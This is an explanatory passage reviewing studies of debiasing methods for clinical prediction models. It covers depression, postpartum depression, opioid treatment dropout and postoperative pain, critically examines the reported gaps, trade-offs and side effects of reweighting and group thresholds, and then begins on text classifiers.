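Separate thresholds use a protected attribute openly, and the law is strictest about this in employment. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests. For clinical tools, Section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act, prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. These programmes must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A threshold that depends on race would probably fall under that duty. In the European Union, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must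 delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, grew out of a European Commission proposal to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The permission suits an audit better than an ethnicity-based threshold, which needs every new patient's ethnicity. Thresholds based on sex or age do not depend on this permission, because neither is a specially protected category of data.

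## How well did these methods work in predicting depression from tabular data?

Dang and colleagues ran the widest comparison so far, applying five debiasing methods to four datasets. They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on each dataset. The balanced accuracies below are for logistic regression before debiasing, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset | People | Share with depression | Features (up to) | Source of the label | Balanced accuracy |
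|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN | 911 | 40% | 23 | Questionnaire at age 18 | 0.621 |
| FUUS | 4,184 | 13% | 62 | Short screen, then a medical assessment | 0.615 |
| NHANES | 36,259 | 9% | 86 | Score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 questionnaire | 0.719 |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 4% | 143 | Later hospital diagnosis or self-report | 0.729 |

LONGSCAN followed American children with varying exposure to maltreatment from age 4 to 18. FUUS covers students at a compulsory medical visit in Nice, and NHANES is a survey of randomly chosen Americans. UK Biobank recruited adults at 22 British centres, and the researchers kept only those without depression at the start. The features include income, medical history, lifestyle and traumatic events. For NHANES, the researchers left out answers about mood, sleep, diet and exercise, along with drugs specific to depression, because these could have revealed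 the label.

### The gaps before correction

In every dataset, the classifiers identified a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men. The equal opportunity gap was 0.41 in LONGSCAN, 0.17 in NHANES and 0.11 in UK Biobank. In FUUS, where depression was about equally common in both sexes, the gap was not statistically significant.

Other gaps also tended to favour the group with more depression. Depression was more common among low-income people than high-income people, and among foreign students than French students. The classifiers found a larger share of the cases in both of these higher-rate groups. The classifiers also did better for people with diabetes or cardiovascular disease. Most racial gaps were not statistically significant, but in LONGSCAN the classifier found a clearly smaller share of cases among Black participants than among white participants.

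Sex was the most important feature in LONGSCAN and ranked much lower in NHANES and UK Biobank. Dang and colleagues conclude that larger samples and more features reduce bias. That is plausible, but the four datasets also differ in age, country and definition of depression, so comparing them can't establish it. FUUS has more than four times as many people as LONGSCAN, yet its classifier was no more accurate. The number of useful features may matter more than the number of people, since a classifier with few other useful features will rely heavily on sex.

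Dang and colleagues also write that a single threshold gives men in UK Biobank a lower TPR and a higher FPR than women. The claim about the FPR is almost certainly a slip. They report that the model gave men lower scores, and that scores differed by sex among both depressed and healthy people. A single threshold should therefore flag a smaller share of men than women in both groups, which would make both rates lower for men, as they are on the invented screen. Their results fit this, since they show similar patterns for the FPR and the TPR.

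Men have fewer false alarms than women, so lowering the men's threshold can bring both of their error rates closer to the women's. The slip makes this look like a bad idea, because if men already had more false alarms, a lower threshold would widen the difference.

### What the corrections achieved

The simplest of the five methods, which Dang and colleagues call suppression, drops the protected attribute from the data. The others were reweighting, disparate impact removal, calibrated equalized odds and PSTA, their own method, which lowers the threshold for disadvantaged groups.

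All five methods narrowed the gaps to some extent. Reweighting, disparate impact removal and PSTA generally did so without reducing balanced accuracy. Dropping the attribute closed the gaps only partly, because other features carry some of the same information. Calibrated equalized odds reduced balanced accuracy for most attributes, with diabetes as the exception.

Debiasing worked well for income in NHANES. Reweighting, the best method there, cut the gap between income groups from 0.249 to 0.093. Dang and colleagues treat any gap below 0.1 as fair, so the corrected classifier just passes, although the confidence intervals for the groups' TPRs still did not overlap.

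It is less clear whether this result is good for poor people. They were the better-served group because depression was more common among them. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting narrowed such gaps partly by missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. Dang and colleagues welcome the drop in false alarms in the better-served group, but it suggests the same problem, because flagging fewer people usually means finding fewer true cases too. For income, that would mean missing more poor people with depression.

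### The tally

To rank the methods, Dang and colleagues combined balanced accuracy and the equal opportunity gap into one score:

score = 1.25 × balanced accuracy × (1 − gap) / [0.25 × balanced accuracy + (1 − gap)]

This is a harmonic mean that weights balanced accuracy at 80% and fairness at 20%. For a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 and a gap of 0.15, losing one point of balanced accuracy cancels out a five- to six-point reduction in the gap. The researchers chose these weights because they thought it unethical to sacrifice detection of illness for fairness.

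They calculated the score for 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and type of classifier, and counted how often each method came first:

| Method | Times best |
|---|---|
| PSTA | 18 |
| Reweighting | 12 |
| Disparate impact removal | 1 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 1 |
| Dropping the attribute | 0 |

One strength of the formula is that it can penalise levelling down. The invented screen has an overall balanced accuracy of 0.765 and a gap of 0.25, so it scores 0.76. Giving men the women's error rates raises the score to 0.81. Giving women the men's error rates also closes the gap, but balanced accuracy drops to 0.70 and the score to 0.74, which is lower than with no correction.

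### How much the ranking proves

The researchers who designed the top-ranked method also chose the formula for the tally that ranked it first. The preprint by Dang and colleagues reports the same main results without the tally, so they probably chose the formula after seeing how the methods performed. That doesn't make the formula bad, but a different weighting could have changed the ranking.

The lead over reweighting is also small. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still get at least 18 of their 30 combined wins by chance more than a third of the time. This calculation also overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the 32 combinations as independent. They are 16 pairs of dataset and attribute, each counted once for logistic regression and once for boosted trees, and many pairs involve the same people.

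The tally is better evidence that PSTA and reweighting tend to beat the other three methods, though it doesn't show by how much. Disparate impact removal may often have ranked a close third. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025) describes a mental health model that was more accurate for men than for women. An adjustment of this type significantly reduced the difference while keeping accuracy high.

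Calibrated equalized odds may have started at a disadvantage because it assumes that scores match the true probabilities. Only 4% of people in UK Biobank developed depression, so an ordinary logistic regression would give almost nobody a score above 0.5. A balanced accuracy of 0.73 at that threshold suggests that training gave extra weight to depressed people, which pushes scores well above the true probabilities.

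Dang and colleagues left out in-processing methods because these usually depend on the type of model. This is a weak reason to leave out exponentiated gradient, which works with both types of model they used.

The worst result was for sex in LONGSCAN, where balanced accuracy fell significantly under every method. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Another possible explanation is the classifier's reliance on sex. In the invented sample, a screen that uses only sex and flags every woman and no man would correctly flag 120 of the 160 depressed people and clear 360 of the 840 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.59 and its equal opportunity gap would be 1. It could close the gap only by ignoring sex, which would lower its balanced accuracy to 0.50. Features that distinguish depressed men from healthy men would solve this problem, but a larger sample would not.

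Correcting for one attribute also often widened the gap for another. Dropping the attribute seemed most prone to this, while PSTA and calibrated equalized odds were more robust. The risk appears higher when two attributes are negatively correlated. A clinic that corrects its screen for sex therefore has to remeasure the gaps for income and ethnicity. Dang and colleagues suggest treating each combination, such as men with low incomes, as a separate group, but the groups then quickly become small. LONGSCAN has only 363 depressed people to divide among them.

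No independent team appears to have repeated this comparison. Researchers continue to build new depression models. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (Ma, Horvath and colleagues, 2025), for example, used the health records of 12,284 women. But *Analysis of postpartum and other depression detection using machine learning*, a systematic review from 2026, still says that bias in software for detecting postpartum depression "has scarcely been explored".

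### Postpartum depression in insurance claims

The main earlier study of debiasing for depression is by Park, Hu and colleagues (2021), some of them at IBM. According to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*, they used data on nearly 600,000 women covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They built models to predict postpartum depression and the use of mental health services, and compared Black and white women on the disparate impact ratio and the equal opportunity gap. Reweighting reduced bias more than leaving race out of the model, according to a US government agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Comparison of methods to reduce bias from clinical prediction models*.

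The claims showed more postpartum depression among white women. According to Sasseville and colleagues, Park and colleagues compared these rates with population surveys and suspected that doctors were missing symptoms in Black women. Even after debiasing, the models predicted a higher risk for white women than for Black women. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) interpret this as a sign of unequal access to diagnosis and treatment.

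### Preparing a model for a hospital

In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem with a model that an American academic hospital planned to use. The model is a logistic regression with 32 features, including race, mental health history and prescriptions. When it flags a patient at childbirth, the software suggests low-risk measures to the clinician, such as patient education or a referral to a social worker.

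The team tested the model on 8,007 deliveries from 2019, 9,623 from 2020 and 37,673 from a wider research network. In 2019, the hospital recorded postpartum depression about half as often for non-white patients as for white patients (roughly 7% versus 14%, inferred from the published figures). In the research network, the two groups' rates were almost identical.

They compared five corrections. The table shows the 2019 results at a threshold of 0.3, and differences are non-white minus white:

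| Version | TPR | Precision | Disparate impact ratio | Difference in TPR | Difference in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Race set to zero, no retraining | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.62 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Retrained without race | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reweighted, recorded rates | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.49 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Reweighted, published rate | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
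| Reweighted, published rate, without race | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

(The article is inconsistent about whether the other two reweighted versions also left out race.)

The original model already had nearly equal TPRs, so there was little to correct by that measure. Its disparate impact ratio was too low, and no correction raised it to 0.8 on the 2019 data. The four retrained versions all had ratios close to 0.48, which is the ratio of the recorded rates and therefore the ratio a model would have if it predicted the records perfectly.

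Liu and colleagues suspected that the records showed who had received treatment rather than who had been ill. They therefore calculated some of the weights from a published estimate that one in seven mothers develops postpartum depression. The recorded rate for white patients was already about one in seven, and the rate for everyone else was half that. Missed diagnoses among non-white patients would produce this pattern, but so would a true difference in illness. Using the published rate hardly changed the disparate impact ratio. The team warns that if the difference comes from missed diagnoses, their corrected model could perpetuate it.

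They chose the version retrained without race, mainly because it would have missed about 47 of the 788 cases recorded in 2019, compared with about 268 for the model reweighted by recorded rates. Another reason was that clinicians would see the main factors behind each prediction, and the health system's reviewers doubted that clinicians could interpret race correctly or act on it.

However, this comparison makes reweighting look worse than it is. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients regardless of the threshold, was 0.96 or 0.97 for all six versions. The reweighted models therefore ranked patients about as well as the others, and a threshold below 0.3 could probably have caught many of the missed cases, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

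A correction that suits one hospital can be wrong for another. In the research network, the original model had a disparate impact ratio of 0.93 and needed no correction. Reweighting by recorded rates raised the ratio to 1.35, above the upper limit of 1.25, probably because the weights came from a hospital that had recorded depression much more often for white patients.

Dropping the attribute was the choice for this hospital, although it did worse than reweighting in Park and colleagues' study and never came first in Dang and colleagues' tally. Much of the disagreement comes from the criteria used. Liu and colleagues prioritized finding cases and what clinicians could use. They also point out that their patients had both private and public insurance, while Park and colleagues studied only women on Medicaid.

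### When everyone is screened

Wong and colleagues did not take their labels from diagnosis records, although earlier psychiatric diagnoses were among the features. Their hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, offers every woman a depression questionnaire after a live birth, and they used the results as labels for 19,430 patients. Women from ethnic minorities were more likely than white women to screen positive, with odds 1.47 times as high on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on the other. Yet white women were more likely to have had a prescription for psychiatric medication before the birth. (White here means non-Hispanic white.)

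The gap in the models' errors was now reversed. Without reweighting, the models flagged minority women more often than white women, by an average of 24 percentage points, and the FNR was 18 points lower for minority women. Kamiran and Calders's weights almost closed both gaps. The difference in flagging rates fell to 2 points, and the FNR became 2 points higher for minority women.

This is a success by the usual measures, but Wong and colleagues see it as a possible new bias against minority women. White women who screened positive were relatively rare, so the weights gave them more influence, which counteracted a difference in symptoms that appeared in the questionnaires. Health services already miss more depression among minority women, which is a reason to tolerate a model that detects it better in them. Still, the uncorrected models missed many white women with symptoms, who don't benefit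 from other women receiving worse care.

These models were also much less accurate. They ranked a woman who screened positive above one who didn't in only 60% to 64% of pairs, compared with about 96% for the hospital model that predicted recorded diagnoses. This may be partly because past treatment helps predict who will get a diagnosis, while symptoms are harder to predict. If so, the more accurate model is partly predicting access to care.

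### How far the records can be off

Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, measured the undercount directly by linking survey answers from 1,216 women on Medicaid in Michigan to their insurance claims. All the women had reported depression during pregnancy or symptoms afterwards, but only 44.5% of the white women and 27.2% of the Black women had a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder in their claims. The difference did not shrink between 2016 and 2020, despite new recommendations to screen everyone. An earlier survey in seven parts of the United States found no racial difference, but it asked women whether they had received a diagnosis, and Hall and colleagues suspect that some reported their own view of their symptoms instead.

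Undercounting on this scale could explain much of the gap in the hospital's records. If 20% of Black women and 20% of white women had symptoms, diagnosis at the Michigan rates would result in recorded depression for 5.4% of Black women and 8.9% of white women, a ratio of 0.61. The hospital's ratios were 0.48 in 2019 and 0.64 in 2020, although they compare white patients with all other patients, not only with Black patients.

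In that case, reweighting by recorded rates would be roughly right. If Black women are in fact depressed more often, as the Los Angeles questionnaires suggest for minority women in general, the reweighting would correct too little.

Questionnaires also undercount depression. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. They argue that this error is easier to fix than missed diagnoses, because a clinic can lower the questionnaire's cutoff but can't easily reconstruct diagnoses that nobody made.

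## Do the gains hold for other clinical predictions, and when do the methods do harm?

In the depression studies, reweighting and separate thresholds usually narrowed the gap they targeted without lowering balanced accuracy. They do much the same for other clinical predictions. But researchers who measured more than the targeted gap have found extra false alarms, fewer detected cases and, in one hospital's data, a bias that reweighting had created.

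### Predicting who will leave opioid treatment

The newest direct comparison concerns people who take medication for opioid addiction. Many drop out, and clinics can't offer everyone reminders, transport or extra counselling, so a model that predicts who will leave could help staff decide whom to contact. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tested Kamiran and Calders's reweighting, exponentiated gradient and group thresholds on such models.

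The data covered 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019 at US facilities. Four types of model used 25 facts recorded at admission to predict whether the patient would drop out (54% did) and whether treatment would last more than 180 days (39%). None was very accurate. For dropout, they ranked a patient who dropped out above one who didn't in only 66% to 69% of pairs.

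The dropout rate was 60% for Black patients and 53% for white patients. The models turned this difference of 7 points into a much larger one. Gradient boosting, the most accurate type, flagged about 79% of the Black patients who dropped out and 56% of the white patients who did. It also wrongly flagged about 57% of the other Black patients and 30% of the other white patients. (These levels follow from the published gaps and ratios.)

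A weak model can easily exaggerate a difference in this way. It gives most people a score close to the average, which here was near the 0.5 threshold, so a small shift in one group's scores moves many of its members across it. The same happened with age. Half of the patients aged 55 or over stayed for more than 180 days, against 37% of younger patients, and the models' FPRs for this outcome were 33 to 46 percentage points higher for the older group.

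All three methods narrowed the racial gap, with one exception. The table shows the difference in FPR between Black and white patients for dropout, in percentage points:

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighting | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | – |
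| Group thresholds | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

(The researchers left out exponentiated gradient for the neural network because they considered weighted training unstable there, although they did train it with Kamiran and Calders's weights.)

The methods also made detection more equal. For gradient boosting, the lower of the two groups' true positive rates rose from 71% of the higher one to between 97% and 99%, depending on the method. Leaving race, ethnicity and age out of the models hardly changed their accuracy but did not remove the gaps.

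The gaps closed partly because results got worse for white patients. Among patients who didn't drop out, uncorrected logistic regression wrongly flagged about 65% of Black patients and 35% of white patients. Group thresholds brought both figures to about 50%, and reweighting brought both to about 42%. Because 84% of the patients were white, the thresholds would add roughly 20,000 false alarms among white patients across the whole dataset and prevent about 3,500 among Black patients. With some combinations of model and method, the false positive rate rose in both groups. Wang and colleagues also report that the corrections sometimes reduced overall predictive performance.

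The change may not help Black patients either. A flag in this setting is meant to bring help. Group thresholds don't change the scores, so lowering the FPR for Black patients generally lowers their TPR too, and the corrected model would find fewer of the Black patients who go on to drop out. Wong and colleagues raised a similar concern about reweighting their postpartum models.

Wang and colleagues counted patients as dropouts only if they stopped coming. They grouped patients whose treatment ended because the clinic expelled them, they went to prison or they died with those who completed treatment. Some of the false alarms were therefore not clearly mistakes, because those patients' treatment did end badly.

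The results for age were less consistent. For dropout, reweighting reduced the FPR gap between patients under 55 and older patients from 10.8 to 2.6 points for logistic regression and from 8.7 to 0.4 for the random forest. But it widened the gap from 5.3 to 7.5 points for gradient boosting and from 4.4 to 7.4 for the neural network. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe all four changes as reductions. They also compared three age bands by ratio, and reweighting helped all four models on that measure.

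For stays over 180 days, group thresholds left the neural network with FPR gaps of 14.9 points by race and 37.2 points by age, about as large as without correction. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hardt and colleagues' method can also flag a random share of the people between two thresholds. Another possible cause is that the thresholds suited the validation data but not new patients.

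Their advice on choosing a method depends mainly on who controls the model. They suggest reweighting as a first option for a team that can retrain its model, exponentiated gradient for a team that wants to set a limit on a particular gap, and group thresholds for a clinic that can't retrain its model. This is sensible, but how well group thresholds work depends on the model. In their own results, the same threshold method nearly closed the racial gap on three models and left most of it on the fourth.

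### A smaller gap in flags and a larger gap in detection

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, trained a random forest to predict which patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days. They then trained a second version with two changes: weights that depended on race, and extra features that marked missing data. The table shows the results on 20,203 hospital stays:

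| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Largest difference in flagging rates between racial groups | 0.206 | 0.124 |
| Lowest TPR divided by highest TPR | 0.444 | 0.291 |

The second version improved demographic parity, but its TPR for the worst-served racial group was less than a third of its TPR for the best-served group. A hospital that measured only demographic parity would miss this gap. Demographic parity may have improved because the second version flagged fewer patients overall, which tends to shrink the difference between flagging rates even if detection becomes less equal.

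The evidence is weak, though. The 95% intervals for the two TPR ratios run from 0.22 to 0.69 and from 0.10 to 0.55, so the drop could be due to chance in small groups. The study also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the extra features. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's weights, these don't depend on who returned to hospital. They only make the racial mix of the training data resemble that of a target population, which leaves the link between race and readmission in place.

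When the researchers repeated the exercise on synthetic insurance claims, the difference in flagging rates rose from 0.693 to 0.730. They conclude that the second version traded some goals against others, and they don't consider it ready for clinical use.

### How reweighting created a bias

The clearest case of harm comes from a model that predicts pain after surgery. Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, used the records of 14,263 orthopaedic patients at a Florida hospital. Their gradient-boosting model predicted whether a patient's average pain on the day after surgery would be above 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, as it was for 61% of patients. Anaesthetists could use such a warning to plan a nerve block.

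Davoudi and colleagues checked five measures for each of seven attributes: age, sex, race, language, health literacy, insurance type and neighbourhood deprivation. For each measure, they divided one group's result by a reference group's and called the model biased if the ratio was below 0.8 or above 1.25. By this standard, the model was biased by age, race, insurance and deprivation, but not by sex, health literacy or language.

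They then reweighted the training data for one attribute at a time. For language, the results for patients who didn't speak English, compared with those who did, changed as follows:

| Ratio, non-English to English speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TPR (equal opportunity ratio) | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| FPR | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 1.30 |

Three ratios that had been within the accepted range moved outside it. The new bias favours the minority, because the model finds a larger share of their severe pain and raises fewer false alarms. Since no TPR can exceed 1, a ratio of 1.35 means the TPR for English speakers was at most 0.74, down from 0.82. English speakers were 98% of the patients, and 8,562 of them had severe pain, so the correction would cause the model to miss at least 600 more of these patients.

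Kamiran and Calders's weights are unlikely to have done so much damage. Only 229 patients didn't speak English, and 52% of them had severe pain, compared with 61% of English speakers. Their formula would give the 229 patients weights of 1.16 or 0.82 and leave everyone else's almost exactly at 1. Davoudi and colleagues describe weights based on the number of patients in each group. If these made all four combinations of language and pain equally common, a patient with severe pain who didn't speak English would count 71 times as much as an English speaker with severe pain. The model would then have fitted the 229 patients better and the other 14,000 or so worse. This case is therefore more evidence against drastic weights for very small groups than against reweighting in general. It is also a reason not to correct a gap that is already small.

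Reweighting by neighbourhood deprivation failed in another way, reducing the bias by deprivation but increasing the bias by race. Before reweighting, the only racial ratio outside the accepted range was the FPR, which was 1.36 times as high for non-white patients as for white patients. Afterwards, both the FPR ratio and the ratio of flagging rates were outside the range. Reweighting by race reduced the racial bias. The racial bias may have grown under deprivation weights because the model still had race and insurance type as inputs and relied on them more once the weights made deprivation less useful. Dang and colleagues saw similar side effects in the depression data.

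The choice of reference group also affects what counts as bias. Davoudi and colleagues compared older patients with those aged 40 or younger. The model predicted severe pain for every one of these younger patients, including the 19% who had little pain, so its TPR and FPR were both 1.00. Its TPR for patients aged 65 or over was only 0.52, so it counts as biased against them. Yet it distinguished severe from mild pain only for the older patients, and matching the younger patients' error rates in every group would make it useless for everyone.

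### What penalties did to hospital risk models

The largest early test of debiasing on clinical data gave discouraging results. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models with penalties for differences between groups, in 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. A conference poster (Pfohl, 2020) gives the cohort sizes as 198,644 from Stanford's hospital records, 8,074,571 from the Optum database and 26,170 from MIMIC-III, an intensive care database.

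The penalties compared the whole distribution of scores, either by its average or by its full shape, which is stricter than comparing flags at one threshold. The strictest version of equalized odds requires two groups to have identical ROC curves, so that their error rates match at every threshold. If an outcome is harder to predict in one group, training can usually achieve this most easily by levelling down.

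The penalties worsened several measures of performance within the groups in almost every experiment. This is more serious than a drop in average accuracy, which could hide a gain for a small disadvantaged group. Their effect on differences in calibration between groups varied across databases and outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof already implied some conflict with calibration when base rates differ between groups.

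These results don't show that every method does the same amount of harm. For instance, setting a separate threshold for each group can't worsen the ranking of patients within a group, which fits with Cruz and Hardt's later results on large tabular datasets.

Pfohl and colleagues argued more broadly that fairness measures don't account for why health differs between groups or what a clinic does with a prediction, and urged researchers to look beyond them. Since then, some researchers, including Ionescu and colleagues, have examined more closely who is worse off after a correction.

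*Designing equitable algorithms* judges a model by whether it gives each patient the advice that is best for them. Its example is diabetes screening, which is worthwhile only if a patient's risk is high enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Risk differs by race and ethnicity among otherwise similar patients, so a model without this information underestimates the risk of some Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and advises them against a test that would benefit them. It also recommends the test to some white patients whose risk is too low. The paper therefore counts removing race and ethnicity from a model as a source of harm, even though this looks like the most neutral correction.

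The argument depends on accurate labels. If doctors miss diabetes more often in one group, a model that uses group membership as an input will recommend the test to too few people in that group.

### When the recorded group is wrong

Every method except dropping the attribute requires data on which group each person belongs to, and these records are often incomplete or wrong. Suppose a clinic's records give the wrong sex for 20% of the women and 20% of the men in the invented depression screen, regardless of their health or scores. The people with depression who are recorded as men are then 32 men and 24 women, and the screen flags 34 of these 56 people (61%). Those recorded as women are 96 women and 8 men, and it flags 76 of these 104 (73%). The equal opportunity gap appears to be 0.12, about half its true value of 0.25.

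The errors also weaken the correction. Suppose the clinic lowers the threshold for recorded men to a level that would find 30 of the 40 depressed men if the records were correct. Because 8 of the 40 are recorded as women and keep the old threshold, the screen finds only 28. Some women recorded as men also get flags intended for men. The same error rate harms the smaller group more, because many of its recorded members actually belong to the larger group.

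When records don't include a person's group, researchers sometimes infer it. Analysts of lending and health insurance, for example, often estimate race from surname and address, which works poorly for people who changed their surname after an interracial marriage. Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, measured how such errors affect six debiasing methods. They used no clinical data and measured fairness only by the disparate impact ratio.

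One study changed the recorded group for a chosen share of people in two tabular datasets, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit card customers. When the recorded group was correct for more than 90% of people, group thresholds gave the fairest results. At 70% to 80%, all six methods performed about equally well. Below 50%, the methods that use the group only during training made the disparity worse because they helped the wrong group.

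Group thresholds and disparate impact removal, by contrast, had the least effect when half of the group labels were wrong, and worked again as the share of wrong labels approached 100%. If every man is recorded as a woman and every woman as a man, the records still separate the two groups perfectly, so a method that makes the groups equal can work even though the labels are swapped.

Wang and Singh also tried real inferences instead of artificial errors. They trained a classifier to predict the party of 736 American politicians from their tweets, with gender as the protected attribute. Without correction, the disparate impact ratio was 0.52. One program that guessed gender from tweets and images was right for 83% of the men and 68% of the women. The table shows the ratio after each correction, and how much of the improvement survived when the method used the guesses:

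| Method | Ratio with true gender | Ratio with guessed gender | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.90 | 0.69 | 46% |
| Reweighting | 0.91 | 0.72 | 51% |
| Disparate impact removal | 0.84 | 0.67 | 47% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.86 | 0.68 | 47% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.89 | 0.73 | 57% |
| Group thresholds | 0.94 | 0.71 | 46% |

All six methods passed the four-fifths rule when they used true gender, but none passed with guessed gender. Each method still kept about half of its benefit, and balanced accuracy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. The differences between the methods are probably too small to matter, since the test set, a fifth of the sample, has only about 147 people.

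Wang and Singh conclude from all three datasets that disparate impact removal is least sensitive to errors in group membership, and that resampling and group thresholds are most sensitive. On the politicians' data, however, exponentiated gradient lost less than disparate impact removal, which lost little partly because it had achieved the least to begin with. They recommend inferring group membership only if the guesses are right at least 75% of the time. This rule is too simple for a medical screen because it is based on a measure that ignores missed cases, and because a clinic can't know how accurate its guesses are without a sample of patients whose group it has confirmed.

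### What each method has to know

Errors in the group matter most for methods that use it for every new patient:

| Method | Group needed to build the correction | Group needed for each new patient | Effect of a wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the attribute | No | No | None |
| Reweighting, resampling | Yes, for the training data | No | Weaker correction overall |
| Penalties, worst-group loss, adversarial debiasing, exponentiated gradient | Yes, for the training data | No | Weaker correction overall |
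| Disparate impact removal | Yes, for the training data | Yes | Also gives the patient the wrong feature values |
| Group thresholds, reject option, calibrated equalized odds | Yes, for a sample with known outcomes | Yes | Also gives the patient the wrong threshold or score |

The methods in the second and third rows also need each new patient's group if the model takes it as an input. Whichever method a clinic chooses, even dropping the attribute, it needs to know the group of each patient in a test sample to check whether the gap has closed. A clinic that records no ethnicity therefore can't tell whether its screen works equally well across ethnic groups.

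Using a separate threshold for each group also requires a rule for patients who don't fit the groups. The opioid data had nine racial categories, but Wang and colleagues evaluated only Black and white patients because many of the other groups were small. A clinic that adopted separate thresholds on that basis would have none for an Asian patient or for someone who declined to state their race. It could use the original threshold for them, but nobody would have checked the resulting error rates. Reweighting avoids this problem at the point of care, though the weights for very small groups are unreliable, as the pain study illustrates.

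### How much of this has reached patients

Reviews of the field report more favourable results than these individual studies. Of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues examined, 30 reported that their strategy reduced bias, three reported that it was ineffective and two could see no effect. Every study that changed the training data or the training procedure reported success. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of models based on health records up to December 2023. Of the 15 that tried to reduce bias, 12 reported an improvement, two saw little change and one had mixed results.

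These success rates are hard to interpret because the researchers judged their own work. Gadhoumi and colleagues found no common definition of an effective correction, and no study in which researchers had asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter to them. They suspect that journals publish more positive results than negative ones. Many of the studies also used general measures such as the area under the ROC curve, which can't show whether a threshold misses more cases in one group. Of the 20 studies Chen and colleagues reviewed, 8 used only such measures.

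Whether a study finds harm also depends on how much it measures. Davoudi and colleagues found the harm by race only because they checked attributes other than the one they had corrected for. A review that counts reported successes can't show side effects that the original studies didn't measure.

All 35 studies in Gadhoumi and colleagues' review analysed past records, 29 of them with American data, and none tested a correction in a working clinic. Chen and colleagues found that no hospital had deployed any of the models they reviewed. The opioid, diabetes and pain studies are retrospective too, so they can't show whether a more equal model leads to more equal care.

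One hospital system's existing use of a model to warn staff when a patient is deteriorating gives a clearer idea of what such a test might measure. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* is an audit of how the model's effects varied between groups of patients, not a trial of a debiasing method. The model detected deterioration about equally well across groups. After its introduction, 1.6% of patients not in palliative care died in hospital, compared with 2.1% in the control period, and no group's change differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

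The analysis also covered what staff did after an alert. They had fixed steps to take for high-risk patients, including a reassessment and a conversation about the goals of care. These steps may have helped a group whose care had been less well documented. A debiased model could have equal error rates and still leave care unequal if staff respond to the same alert differently for different patients. A study of past records can't measure how staff would have responded to alerts they never received.

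## What changes when a classifier reads text instead of a table?

A table records a person's group in its own column, whereas in a text the signs of it are spread over many words. A doctor's note may contain "she", a first name, and mentions of a hysterectomy and a visit from a husband, each of which suggests that the patient is a woman. Topic, dialect and even length can also reveal a group. Deleting the protected attribute did little to reduce bias with tables, and in text it can't be deleted by removing a single field.

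A modern text classifier starts from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text, a stage called pretraining. The model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. BERT, a widely used language model from Google, produces 768 numbers in its standard version. No single number stands for sex or poor sleep the way a table column does, because information about both is mixed across many numbers. A final layer, in effect a logistic regression on the embedding, computes the score. Developers can train only this layer or fine-tune the whole model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task.

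### Whose group counts?

Each row of a clinical table describes one person, so it is clear whose sex or ethnicity matters. A text can involve several people:

| The group belongs to | Example | Is it known for a new text? |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Someone who answers interview questions or writes a tweet | Only if the author states it or someone infers it |
| The person described | The patient in a doctor's note, the subject of a biography | Often, from the patient's record or the pronouns |
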